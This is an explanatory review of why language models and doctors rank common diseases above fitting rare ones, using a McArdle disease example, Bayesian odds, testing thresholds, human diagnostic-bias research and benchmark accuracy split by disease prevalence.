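# Common diagnoses crowding out rare diseases in the clinical reasoning of language models

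## When is it a mistake to name the common disease?

Large language models can list possible diagnoses from a description of a patient's symptoms. A model may crowd out a rare disease that fits the findings by ranking a common one first or listing only common ones. But the common disease is usually the right answer, because it is what most patients have. Anyone counting a model's errors therefore needs a rule for deciding when naming the common disease was a reasonable judgment and when it was a mistake.

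When a twelve-year-old boy's legs ache and tire within minutes of starting to run, his doctor might think of growing pains. But suppose the boy adds that the pain fades if he slows down for a while, and that he can then keep going, and his mother remembers that his urine was dark after a cross-country race. Those details fit McArdle disease, an inherited disorder in which the muscles lack an enzyme they need to draw sugar from their own stores. The improvement, known as the "second wind", comes after six to ten minutes, when the muscles turn to fats and sugar from the blood. In *Searching for Clues in the Diagnosis of McArdle Disease*, Uysal, Li and Claytor (2025) describe it as unique to the disease and list growing pains among the usual wrong explanations for the symptoms. Of their 15 patients at the Cleveland Clinic, ten had first received a wrong diagnosis, and the median delay was 11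 years.

### The terms

Under the European definition, a rare disease affects fewer than about 1 person in 2,000. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use that limit in their meta-analysis, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, and EU rules on orphan medicines state it as five in 10,000. "Ultra-rare" has no settled meaning. Nguyen and colleagues use it for diseases that affect fewer than 1 person per million, while Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use it for those that affect fewer than 10 per million.

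Most rare-disease patients have one of a small number of the less rare diseases. In *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019) analysed the European database Orphanet and found that 84.5% of the diseases they could classify affect fewer than one person in a million, while 4.2% of the diseases account for roughly 80% of the patients. Accuracy can therefore look quite different depending on whether it weights every disease or every patient equally.

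The base rate, or prior, is how common a disease is among comparable patients, before anyone considers this patient's findings. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the findings are under one disease than under another. (Textbooks usually compare people who have a disease with people who don't, but the method works just as well for two named diseases.)

A differential diagnosis is the ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings. Recall@k is the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k on that list. Recall@1 counts only the top answer. Jiang and colleagues asked each model for five diseases per patient, so they also report Recall@5.

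### A worked example

Suppose the boy has either growing pains or McArdle disease, but not both. Suppose also that growing pains affect 1 person in 100, a round number rather than a measured rate. *Genotypic and phenotypic features of all Spanish patients with McArdle disease* (Santalla, Nogales-Gadea and colleagues, 2017) gives 1 in 100,000 as the accepted prevalence of McArdle disease among Americans of European descent. Before the doctor hears anything about running, the odds are therefore 1,000 to 1 in favour of growing pains.

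Bayes' rule says how findings change those odds:

odds after the findings = odds before the findings × likelihood ratio

Suppose the doctor has heard only about the second wind, and that this story is 80 times more probable under the rare disease than under the common one. The odds for the rare disease rise from 1/1,000 to 80/1,000, or 0.08, which is a probability of 0.08/1.08, about 7%. MedCalc's *Likelihood ratio*, a statistics reference page, counts any ratio above 10 as strong evidence, but even with a ratio of 80, about 93 of every 100 boys with exactly this story have the common disease. Naming the common disease first is therefore the right judgment, even for the seven boys who turn out to have the rare one.

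Suppose the patient also has dark urine, and the two findings together are 8,000 times more probable under the rare disease than under growing pains. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of the rare disease, a probability of about 89%. A doctor or model that still ranks growing pains first has made an error.

The Spanish data allow a rough check of whether ratios like these are realistic. Of the McArdle patients with a recorded answer, 91.5% reported a second wind. If 1 in 100 patients with the common disease described something similar, the ratio for that finding would be about 90. Half of the Spanish patients had repeated episodes of dark urine, a sign of muscle breakdown. If 1 in 200 patients with the common disease did too, the ratio for that finding would be about 100, and multiplying the two ratios would give roughly 9,000. The figures for the common disease are guesses, and multiplying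 the ratios is valid only if the two findings occur independently of each other within each disease. The McArdle figures are also uncertain. Only 8 of the 15 Cleveland patients had a second wind on record, which would cut the ratio for that finding from about 90 to about 50.

It is also an error to ignore how common a disease is. *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making*, Mandell's chapter in the Merck Manual, describes a healthy 20-year-old man with sudden, severe chest and back pain. His symptoms resemble those of a tear in the aorta, but such tears are so rare at that age that a doctor should consider likelier causes first, such as a collapsed lung. Psychologists call this error base rate neglect. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with breast screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the mammogram detects 80% of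 cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer. Physicians often estimate a much higher percentage.

The correct first answer for the boy can also depend on how common McArdle disease is assumed to be. Uysal and colleagues cite prevalence estimates from US gene-sequencing data of between 1 in 7,650 and 1 in 42,355, far higher than the accepted figure. Santalla and colleagues counted only diagnosed patients in Spain and arrived at about 1 in 140,000. With the second wind alone (a ratio of 80), the probability of McArdle disease is 5% on the Spanish count and 51% on the highest American estimate, so it should be the first answer only on the American estimate. Adding the dark urine raises those probabilities to 85% and 99%, so McArdle disease should come first on either figure. Evidence that a model crowds out rare diseases is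 much more convincing when the correct answer is the same whichever prevalence estimate is used.

The clinical setting matters in the same way. In a neuromuscular clinic, where referral has already filtered out most patients with ordinary aches, the prior odds against McArdle disease might be 50 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. The second wind alone would then raise the probability of McArdle disease to 62%. If the case description omits the setting, the model's answer has to rest on a guess about the prior odds.

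This makes Recall@1 hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues drew their 2,000 test cases from a collection of patients with confirmed genetic diagnoses. Such a collection would include the seven boys with McArdle disease but none of the 93 with growing pains. A perfect reasoner who knew only about the second wind and used ordinary population priors would name growing pains every time, so its Recall@1 on the seven boys would be zero. A low Recall@1, such as the 43% that Nguyen and colleagues obtained by pooling 15 studies, therefore doesn't by itself show that models weigh the evidence badly.

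### What to rank first, what to list and what to test

The boy with a 7% chance of McArdle disease should hear that growing pains are the most likely explanation, but that doesn't mean his doctor should forget about McArdle disease.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out the standard way to think about this. It derives two cut-offs for the probability of a disease. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

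A simplified calculation can assume that missing the disease is 50 times as bad as running a needless test. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is 50 × p from skipping the test and 1 × (1 − p) from running it. The two are equal when p = 1/51, or about 2%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general formula for this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of acting on a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of acting on one who doesn't.

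The boy's 7% probability is well above that threshold. Testing 100 boys like him would mean about 93 needless tests, which count as 93 units of harm, but would avoid seven missed diagnoses, which count as 350. Testing could start with a blood sample to measure creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. It was raised in 98% of the Spanish patients with a result on file and in 930 of the 931 measurements from Cleveland.

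The formula covers a choice between acting and not acting when no further test is available. The calculation above treats the test as the act and assumes that it never misses a case. If it missed one case in five, the threshold would rise from 2.0% to 2.4%, which would not change the decision about the boy. Pauker and Kassirer's full version accounts for the test's accuracy. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports thresholds that a South African study derived from doctors' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. If no further test was available, treating a stable hospital patient became worthwhile at a probability of about 80%. If a rapid molecular test was available, running it was worthwhile at 8%. For an unstable patient the figures were 3.4% and 0.08%, so a disease can be worth testing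 for even when it is very unlikely.

A test that is invasive, expensive or scarce needs a higher probability of disease to justify it, as de Rooij and colleagues point out. But Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the classic thresholds lead to too little testing when a test gives a graded result, because they assume a fixed accuracy. Few doctors know these thresholds, either. In the tuberculosis studies, physicians said they would not treat below a probability of 20% to 50%, while the calculated threshold was 2% to 3%. Those thresholds are for treatment, so they don't transfer directly to the boy, but a doctor who applied a 20% cut-off to testing would send him home.

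The most probable disease should come first on a differential. The rest of the list is for diseases that might change the next step, so the stakes matter as well as the probability. A treatable disease at 7% deserves a place more than a harmless one at 10%. A 2% threshold would still limit the length of the list. If the candidate diseases exclude one another, their probabilities add up to at most 100%, so no more than 50 can reach 2% at once, though a five-item list allows far fewer.

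A model can therefore fail the boy even when its first answer is good, if it lists five common complaints and leaves out McArdle disease. Mandell's *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies* warns doctors against the same mistake of rounding a very small probability down to zero. Doctors also have a related habit, called premature closure, of committing to a diagnosis before they have enough information to support it.

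### Over-weighted priors and missing knowledge

How could a model end up with growing pains at the top when the evidence gives McArdle disease 89%? One possibility is that it gives the base rate too much weight. A simple formula captures the idea. It is purely illustrative, and nobody should read it as a description of what happens inside a language model:

score = likelihood × prior^a

The likelihood is the probability of the findings if the patient has the disease, and the exponent a sets how heavily the prior counts. With a = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. With a above 1, common diseases gain an unfair advantage, which is crowding out. With a below 1, the model over-calls rare diseases, and at a = 0 it ignores base rates entirely. Dividing the rare disease's score by the sum of both scores gives the probability that such a model would assign to it:

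| Weight on the prior (a) | Second wind only (ratio 80) | Second wind and dark urine (ratio 8,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 99.6% |
| 1 (correct) | 7% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 2 | under 0.01% | 0.8% |

At a = 1.5, the 89% falls to about 20%, and growing pains takes first place. The switch happens at an exponent of about 1.3, so the distortion doesn't need to be extreme. In the other column, with the second wind alone, growing pains was already the right first answer, and a model with a = 1.5 still gives it. But the probability of McArdle disease drops from 7% to 0.3%, far below the 2% at which a test is worthwhile, and someone who checked only the top answer would miss this error.

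The model may also weigh base rates correctly but have learned too little about the rare disease. Suppose it has learned that McArdle disease causes a second wind but not that it causes dark urine. It then treats the dark urine as uninformative and uses a likelihood ratio of 80 when the true ratio is 8,000. It calculates a 7% probability of McArdle disease and names growing pains with 93% confidence, which follows correctly from what it has learned.

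Both failures put the same wrong diagnosis at the top of the list, so the answer alone doesn't distinguish them. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, Wang, Yang and Guo (2026) tried to separate them by reading the reasoning that four models wrote out in the cases they got wrong. They recorded "frequency-based matching bias" when a model identified clues to the rare disease but still ranked a common one first, and a failure to recognise specific features when it passed over a decisive clue in the case description. The second label covers more than missing knowledge, because a model may have learned what a clue means and still miss it in a long case history.

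A more direct check is to ask the model, separately, which disease causes leg pain that eases after several minutes of exercise and dark urine after a hard run. If it can't answer, giving it a description of McArdle disease might be enough. If it names the disease but still puts growing pains first for the boy, more facts about the disease are unlikely to help.

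## How do doctors come to miss rare diseases?

Doctors miss rare diseases too, and researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether biased thinking or missing knowledge is to blame. These are close to the two explanations for why a model ranks growing pains ahead of McArdle disease, and researchers have tried to tell them apart in experiments with human participants.

### How long patients wait

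The broadest European figures come from Rare Barometer, a survey programme run by the patient organisation EURORDIS. In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 6,507 people in 41 countries with more than 1,600 rare diseases between them. On average, 4.7 years passed between the first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. Some very long waits raise that average: half of the respondents were diagnosed within about nine months, while a quarter waited more than five years. Little of the delay came from patients putting off a visit. They first saw a professional after about five months on average, and then waited another 4.3 years for a diagnosis.

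The wait varied greatly with age and was longest, at a median of 5.3 years, for people whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19, as the boy's did.

About 73% of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis, but the survey defined the term broadly. It included symptoms attributed to another physical disease, as well as symptoms that were neglected, not taken seriously or put down to psychological causes. The share who were given the name of a wrong disease is probably lower. Respondents with a misdiagnosis waited a median of 1.3 years, against 0.2 years for the rest, although a long search also leaves more time for misdiagnoses.

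These figures rely on the recollections of volunteers, many of them recruited through patient organisations and Facebook advertisements. The analysis also excludes everyone who still has no diagnosis. Reported delays are somewhat shorter in one Italian region. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* (2025) reports a mean of 3.4 years among 7,909 patients, 46% of whom waited more than a year.

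Some of this time is spent waiting for referrals rather than lost to poor reasoning. In *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases* (2022), which covers 1,216 Spanish patients, waiting more than six months for a referral after the first visit was the largest contributor, accounting for an estimated 30% of the diagnoses that took over a year. But many delays do seem to start with a doctor who never thinks of a rare disease. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *RareLens* that doctors don't order the right tests if they don't consider a rare disease at the first visit.

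The same failure is common in general medicine. For *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 people admitted to Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52. In 40 of these cases, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis.

### Premature closure and its relatives

Much of the vocabulary for these mistakes comes from emergency medicine, where doctors make many decisions quickly. *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making* (Croskerry, 2002) lists 30 biases and failed shortcuts, five of which apply directly to rare diseases.

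A vivid first symptom can lead a doctor to settle on a diagnosis too soon, which is called premature closure. Croskerry also blames doctors' tiredness and their wish to be finished.

Anchoring means fixing on details from the start of the story and adjusting too little when new ones arrive. A doctor has anchored if they settle on a diagnosis after hearing "twelve years old, aching legs" and don't reconsider it when the mother mentions dark urine. Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2014), in *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, tested something similar by adding conspicuous but misleading details to written cases. In complex cases, doctors gave the right diagnosis 43% of the time without these details and 18% of the time when the details came at the beginning. When the details came at the end, accuracy was 36%, which was not reliably different from leaving them out.

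Availability is the tendency to judge a disease more likely because examples come easily to mind. After seeing a patient whose headache turned out to be a bleed around the brain, a doctor is quicker to suspect a bleed in the next patient with a headache. Availability can therefore favour rare diseases, but more often it works against them, because most doctors have no recent case to remember.

"Playing the odds" is deciding that a patient doesn't have a disease because it is uncommon, without any finding that rules it out. Croskerry concedes that this works more often than not. This habit is the closest human counterpart to a language model giving base rates too much weight.

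The last of the five is "zebra retreat". Doctors call a rare diagnosis a zebra, after the advice that the sound of hoofbeats usually means horses. In a zebra retreat, the doctor has the rare disease prominently on the list of possible diagnoses but backs away from it. Croskerry gives many reasons. The tests may be costly and hard to arrange, colleagues may object to the time they take, or the department may be busy. The doctor may be tired, unfamiliar with the disease or afraid of a reputation for chasing exotic diagnoses, or may have underestimated how common the disease is.

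### One hundred diagnostic errors

The best-known evidence for premature closure comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005). The researchers collected 100 errors involving internists, specialists in adult medicine. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors injured the patient, and 33 patients died.

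The researchers read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and noted every contributing factor. Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, they identified 548 factors, or about six per case. Problems with the system, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, played a part in 65% of cases, and problems with thinking in 74%.

Graber and colleagues sorted doctors' thinking problems into three groups, as described in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*: faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering, and faulty synthesis, which covers how a doctor processes and verifies the information. Most of the problems were in synthesis. The most common single cause was premature closure, which the study defined as failing to keep considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Faulty knowledge accounted for only about 3% of errors in the study, according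 to Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*. But the knowledge gaps were mostly in cases of rare conditions, so the overall figure may understate how much ignorance matters for rare diseases.

The 100 cases are all errors, so they include none in which a doctor stopped at the first diagnosis and was right. Without such cases for comparison, the collection can't show how risky it is to stop early.

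### An experiment with recent cases

An experiment can avoid that problem because the researcher decides in advance which cases will be misleading. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (Mamede et al., 2010) tested availability bias this way in 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. Half were in their first year and half in their second.

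The residents began by evaluating the diagnoses of six written cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases on first impressions. Four of the eight resembled a case they had just seen but had a different correct answer. Finally, the residents went back to those four and reanalysed the findings in a structured way, which the researchers called reflection. The scores below are averages out of a possible 4:

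| Residents | New cases, first impression | Lookalike cases, first impression | Lookalike cases, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second-year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

As the theory of availability predicts, the second-year residents did worse on the lookalikes when they had recently seen the earlier case, and they gave its diagnosis twice as often (1.44 times per resident, against 0.72). The first-year residents instead did better on the lookalikes. Recent experience had no overall effect across all 36 residents, so the evidence for bias comes only from the 18 in their second year.

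Reflection raised the scores of both groups. But every resident reflected on cases they had already diagnosed once, and nobody took a second quick look for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from having another try. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes an editorial by Steven Pauker, co-author of the paper on testing thresholds, and John Wong. They objected that the study ignored the extra time reflection takes, and that nobody had explained how to tell when a useful shortcut becomes a bias.

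A larger, later study, *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (2021), used Mamede's method on 117 residents but found no significant effect of the earlier cases.

### Biased thinking or missing knowledge?

Croskerry argued that thinking errors cause most diagnostic errors in emergency departments and that doctors can learn to prevent them. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), he proposed training doctors to monitor their own reasoning and interrupt it where errors are known to be likely.

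Norman, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, disagreed. They accepted that experimenters can induce biases, especially availability, but argued that nobody had established how much these biases contribute to real errors. They put most errors down to gaps in knowledge and argued that people often diagnose bias in hindsight. A reviewer who knows that the boy had McArdle disease will see premature closure in notes that would have looked sensible if he had turned out to have growing pains. *Possible Probable Sure Wrong* (2013), a commentary on the patient-safety site PSNet, also warns of hindsight when people judge diagnostic errors.

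In a reply, *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) pointed out that clinical reasoning is fast, that doctors rarely write it down, and that they may not be aware of it themselves. Bias could therefore be common but leave little trace. This is a fair defence, but it also weakens Graber's study, because its reviewers worked largely from records and couldn't see the reasoning either.

Much of the disagreement comes from the term "premature closure," which describes what a doctor did but not why. A doctor who has never heard of McArdle disease will stop at growing pains because they have no other diagnosis to consider, and a reviewer will record a failure to consider alternatives. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (2023) notes that weak diagnostic skills may underlie premature closure. Graber's finding that doctors stop too early and Norman's claim that they know too little could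 therefore both be true of the same cases.

Sources still disagree about how much bias and lack of knowledge each contribute to diagnostic errors. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) attributes errors largely to bias "rather than deficits in medical knowledge", while *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the two contribute to a comparable degree. For rare diseases, lack of knowledge seems to be the better explanation. Few doctors will ever see most of these diseases, and the few knowledge gaps Graber found were concentrated among them. *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* (2026) describes a study of 324 patients in Galicia, Spain, that attributed diagnostic delay mainly to doctors' lack of knowledge or experience.

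### Trials of the remedies

If doctors miss rare diseases because of bias, they already know enough, and getting them to slow down, look for alternatives or watch for their own biases should help. Those measures should do little if the cause is ignorance, and teaching doctors how to tell similar diseases apart should do more.

Checklists can counter a doctor's bias or fill gaps in their knowledge. Ely, Graber and Croskerry (2011) proposed a general checklist, which prompts the doctor to pause and reconsider, and specific checklists, which list the diagnoses a doctor must not miss for a given complaint. The general checklist relies on what the doctor already knows. A specific checklist for leg pain could remind a doctor of McArdle disease if they had forgotten it, so its success would not be evidence that bias had caused the original mistake.

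Croskerry suggested that doctors stuck on an obvious answer ask "What else might this be?" *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) tested a fuller version of that question. In the study, 186 students diagnosed fictional cases either on first impressions or after a reflection exercise that asked for alternative diagnoses and the evidence on each side. Neither the short nor the long version of the exercise made the students more accurate.

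Other results on reflection are mixed. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* (2020) describes an experiment in which deliberate thought improved residents' accuracy on complex cases, but medical students did worse under the same conditions. According to the review, the residents may have benefited from the extra time and not from reduced bias. In an experiment with dengue fever cases, described in *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (2023), reflection did not always correct errors caused by availability bias. Reflection would plausibly help experienced doctors more than students, because it can only bring to mind diseases a person has already learned about.

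There is little evidence that simply taking longer makes diagnoses more accurate. In the study of 117 residents, correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and wrong ones took 129. This doesn't mean that slowing down does harm, because harder cases probably take longer and also go wrong more often. But if haste were the main cause of error, one would expect wrong diagnoses to take less time than correct ones.

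Norman and colleagues judged teaching doctors about bias to be ineffective, but there is at least one positive result. *10 tips for clinical educators* cites a study by Chew and colleagues in which final-year students who had learned about biases outperformed a control group. However, the study was not a full randomised trial, and its five cases had common biases built into them, so the students were tested on the kind of problem they had just learned about.

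The most informative trial, *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), changed what doctors knew. Mamede and colleagues randomly assigned 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals to practise on cases of diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, comparing the possible diagnoses and receiving feedback. A week later, the researchers primed the residents with a case of inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. All the residents then diagnosed six cases that resembled one of those two diseases but were something else.

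Residents who had not practised on the relevant set were twice as likely to give the primed wrong answer, and their accuracy was 40% lower, according to PSNet's summary of the trial. So the bias was real, but it was much weaker in residents who knew how to tell the alternatives apart. Bias and ignorance partly overlap as causes, since a doctor who knows little about the alternatives has more reason to go with whatever comes to mind.

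The trial supports Norman's side, although Norman and colleagues describe the benefits of reorganising doctors' knowledge as small but consistent. It also doesn't offer a practical solution for rare diseases, because there are more than 6,000 of them, whereas a resident can practise on the main causes of jaundice in an afternoon. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI could help doctors most by supplying relevant knowledge and making it easier to choose between competing diagnoses, but found no study that had tested this directly.

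### What carries over to a language model

The distinction between bias and ignorance also applies to models, and is easier to test in them. The residents in Rotterdam couldn't forget their first answers before they reflected, but a researcher can give a model the boy's case from scratch each time and change one thing. One run could add descriptions of McArdle disease and several other causes of leg pain, since describing McArdle disease alone would give the answer away. Another could add only an instruction to consider alternatives. The researcher could then see which change corrects the answer.

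Other causes of doctors' errors don't apply to language models. A model doesn't get tired. A standalone model in a new conversation has no memory of the previous patient, so it can't repeat the second-year residents' mistake, but the amount of text about each disease in its training data might have a similar effect.

Zebra retreat, in which a doctor considers a rare diagnosis but backs away from it, only partly matches what models do. Wang and colleagues found models that recognized the clues to a rare disease and still ranked a common one first, which looks much like this retreat. But most of Croskerry's reasons for it involve colleagues, reputation or a busy department, and these don't apply to a model. The two that could apply are an underestimated base rate and unfamiliarity with the disease.

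## Are language models less accurate on rarer diseases?

Most of the evidence suggests that language models are less accurate on rarer diseases. In the most direct test so far, small models correctly named about 40% of the less rare diseases but under 5% of the rarest, and even a much larger model lost more than half its accuracy. However, the size of the drop depends heavily on how researchers average the scores, and accuracy did not drop on one very large benchmark.

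### Pooled results

The broadest summary is a meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues. They searched six databases up to February 2026 and found 15 studies, which tested language models on a total of 39,529 rare-disease cases. The pooled Recall@1 was 43.3%, but individual results ranged from 19.3% to 82.0%. Chance explains almost none of that spread, so the pooled figure doesn't describe any particular system well. Standalone models averaged 35.4%. Of the 19 results, 11 came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models.

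The largest gap in accuracy was between two collections of test cases, and models did worse on the one with more of the rarest diseases. *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,185 cases of 421 rare diseases from public datasets and a Beijing hospital. The Phenopacket Store contains published cases of genetic disease, with each patient's findings in a standard code. Pooled Recall@1 was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store. Diseases that affect fewer than 1 person per million make up 29.3% of RareBench and 52.8% of the Phenopacket Store.

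This result is consistent with rarity lowering accuracy, but it is weak evidence. Nguyen and colleagues made the comparison only after their planned ones had failed to explain the spread, and they could match only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases to Orphanet's prevalence data. The two datasets also differed in the kinds of systems tested. Two of the six RareBench results, 55.9% and 82.0%, came from systems that give a model tools or extra knowledge, while both Phenopacket Store results came from standalone models. GPT-4o scored 19.9% in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025), and o1-preview scored 23.6% in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026). The gap between the datasets is smaller when only standalone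 models are compared, since the four standalone results on RareBench range from 32.3% to 55.0%.

The collections also differ in ways unrelated to rarity. MAC Medline has almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases as RareBench, about 30%, yet standalone models diagnosed only 16% to 20% of its cases correctly. RareBench has nearly four cases per disease on average, whereas MAC Medline has 302 cases of 301 diseases.

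Nguyen and colleagues rated all 19 results at high risk of bias. Their rule was strict, because one bad rating in any of seven areas was enough. But for 18 of the 19, the test cases may have been in the models' training data, which would make the models look better than they would with new patients. None of the studies tested a model on new patients as they arrived, and no outside group had repeated any of the results.

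### One collection, split by rarity

A fairer test would give the same models the same kind of case and change only how rare the disease is. Jiang and colleagues came close to this in August 2026. They took all 2,000 of their cases from the Phenopacket Store and gave each model only a list of the patient's coded findings, such as seizures or short stature. They then sorted the cases by the prevalence class that Orphanet gives for the confirmed diagnosis.

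McArdle disease is right at the paper's cutoff of 10 people per million for ultra-rare diseases. Its accepted prevalence puts it at the bottom of the less rare group, but the Spanish count would make it ultra-rare.

The table gives Recall@1 for 12 of the 16 model configurations. The small models have published weights, so a hospital could run them on its own computers.

| Model | Type | Less rare (at least 10 per million) | Ultra-rare (under 10 per million) |
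|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Small | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Small | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Small | 40.5% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Small | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| InternLM2.5-7B | Small | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | Small | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | Medical | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Medical | 40.5% | 6.7% |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Large | 40.5% | 15.8% |
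| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | Large | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | Large | 49.5% | 22.4% |

The small models did reasonably well on the less rare diseases but failed almost completely on the ultra-rare ones, except for Yi-1.5-9B, which did badly on everything. Medical training helped only a little. Accuracy also fell within the ultra-rare group as diseases became rarer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 45.8% of cases right for diseases that affect 10 to 90 people per million, 18.2% for those that affect 1 to 9, and 0.4% (about three cases out of 703) for those that affect fewer than 1.

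DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better, but its accuracy with reasoning still fell from 49.5% to 22.4%. The 22.4% covers only the 849 of 939 ultra-rare cases for which the model returned a usable answer. The missing cases were harder, and counting them as errors lowers the accuracy to about 20%.

A phenotype ranker (a program that compares coded findings with curated disease profiles) got 25.6% of the ultra-rare cases right, so at least some of them were solvable. Overlap between its profiles and the test cases may have inflated that score.

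DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears to be the newest model with published results by disease prevalence. There seem to be none yet for the strongest closed models of late 2026. Those models may well do better on the rarest diseases, since accuracy dropped much less on rarer diseases for DeepSeek-V4-Pro than for the small models.

The two columns also leave out many diseases, because Orphanet documents a prevalence class for only 372 of the 780 in the collection. The language models did nearly as badly on the diseases without a documented class as on the ultra-rare group.

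### Counting diseases instead of cases

Much of the fall from about 40% to under 5% is due to a few famous diseases. In the full collection, the less rare group has 1,167 cases but only 81 diseases, and 405 of the cases are neurofibromatosis type 1, which causes brown skin patches and tumours on the nerves. A model that diagnosed only those 405 cases correctly would score 35% on this group. The ultra-rare cases are spread over 291 diseases, and the most common one accounts for under 10% of the cases, so no single disease can raise the score as much.

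Calculating accuracy for each disease separately and then averaging the results removes this advantage, because neurofibromatosis type 1 counts for only 1/81 of the score for the less rare diseases. A model that recognises only that disease would score about 1%.

When Jiang and colleagues scored the small models this way, accuracy on the less rare diseases fell from about 40% to about 10%, while accuracy on the ultra-rare diseases barely changed, staying between 1.3% and 4.9%. The models had been roughly 9 to 25 times as accurate on the less rare diseases as on the ultra-rare ones, and this ratio shrank to roughly 2 to 6.

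The per-disease figure is the better guide to whether models know less about rarer diseases. The per-case average would suit a clinic whose patients had the same mix of diseases as the collection, but that mix depends on which cases researchers published and curated, and few clinics would see neurofibromatosis type 1 in a third of their less rare cases. Jiang and colleagues give the per-disease figure only for the eight small models, so it is unclear how much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's roughly twofold drop would remain by that measure.

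### A benchmark with no decline

The main evidence on the other side is RareArena, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They built it from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, and set two tasks. In the screening task, the case description stops before any test that could settle the diagnosis, such as genome sequencing. In the confirmation task, it continues until just before the diagnosis itself. The screening task has 49,760 cases of 4,597 diseases, and the confirmation task has 22,901 cases of 3,522 diseases.

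GPT-4o did best of the ten models they tested:

| Task | Recall@1 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 33.1% | 56.9% |
| Confirmation | 64.2% | 85.9% |

GPT-4o also graded the answers, including its own, but its grades agreed closely with those of two clinicians.

Test results made a similar difference to GPT-5 in the RareLens study, where Chen and colleagues tested it on 8,567 cases. Its Recall@1 was 57.1% with only first-visit information and 81.0% once it had laboratory and imaging results. A rare-disease model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much testing the patients had already had.

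RareArena also sorted its results by Orphanet prevalence class. Jiang and colleagues report that accuracy in this analysis did not decline as diseases became rarer, but was linked to how often PubMed mentions a disease.

Jiang and colleagues argue that the two findings don't really conflict. A disease can enter RareArena only if somebody has published a case report about it, and the models learned from the same literature. A one-in-a-million disease with many published cases could appear as often in a model's training data as a much more common one. This is only a partial answer, because the Phenopacket Store also draws on published reports. Neither study can separate the effect of a disease's rarity from the effect of how much people have written about it.

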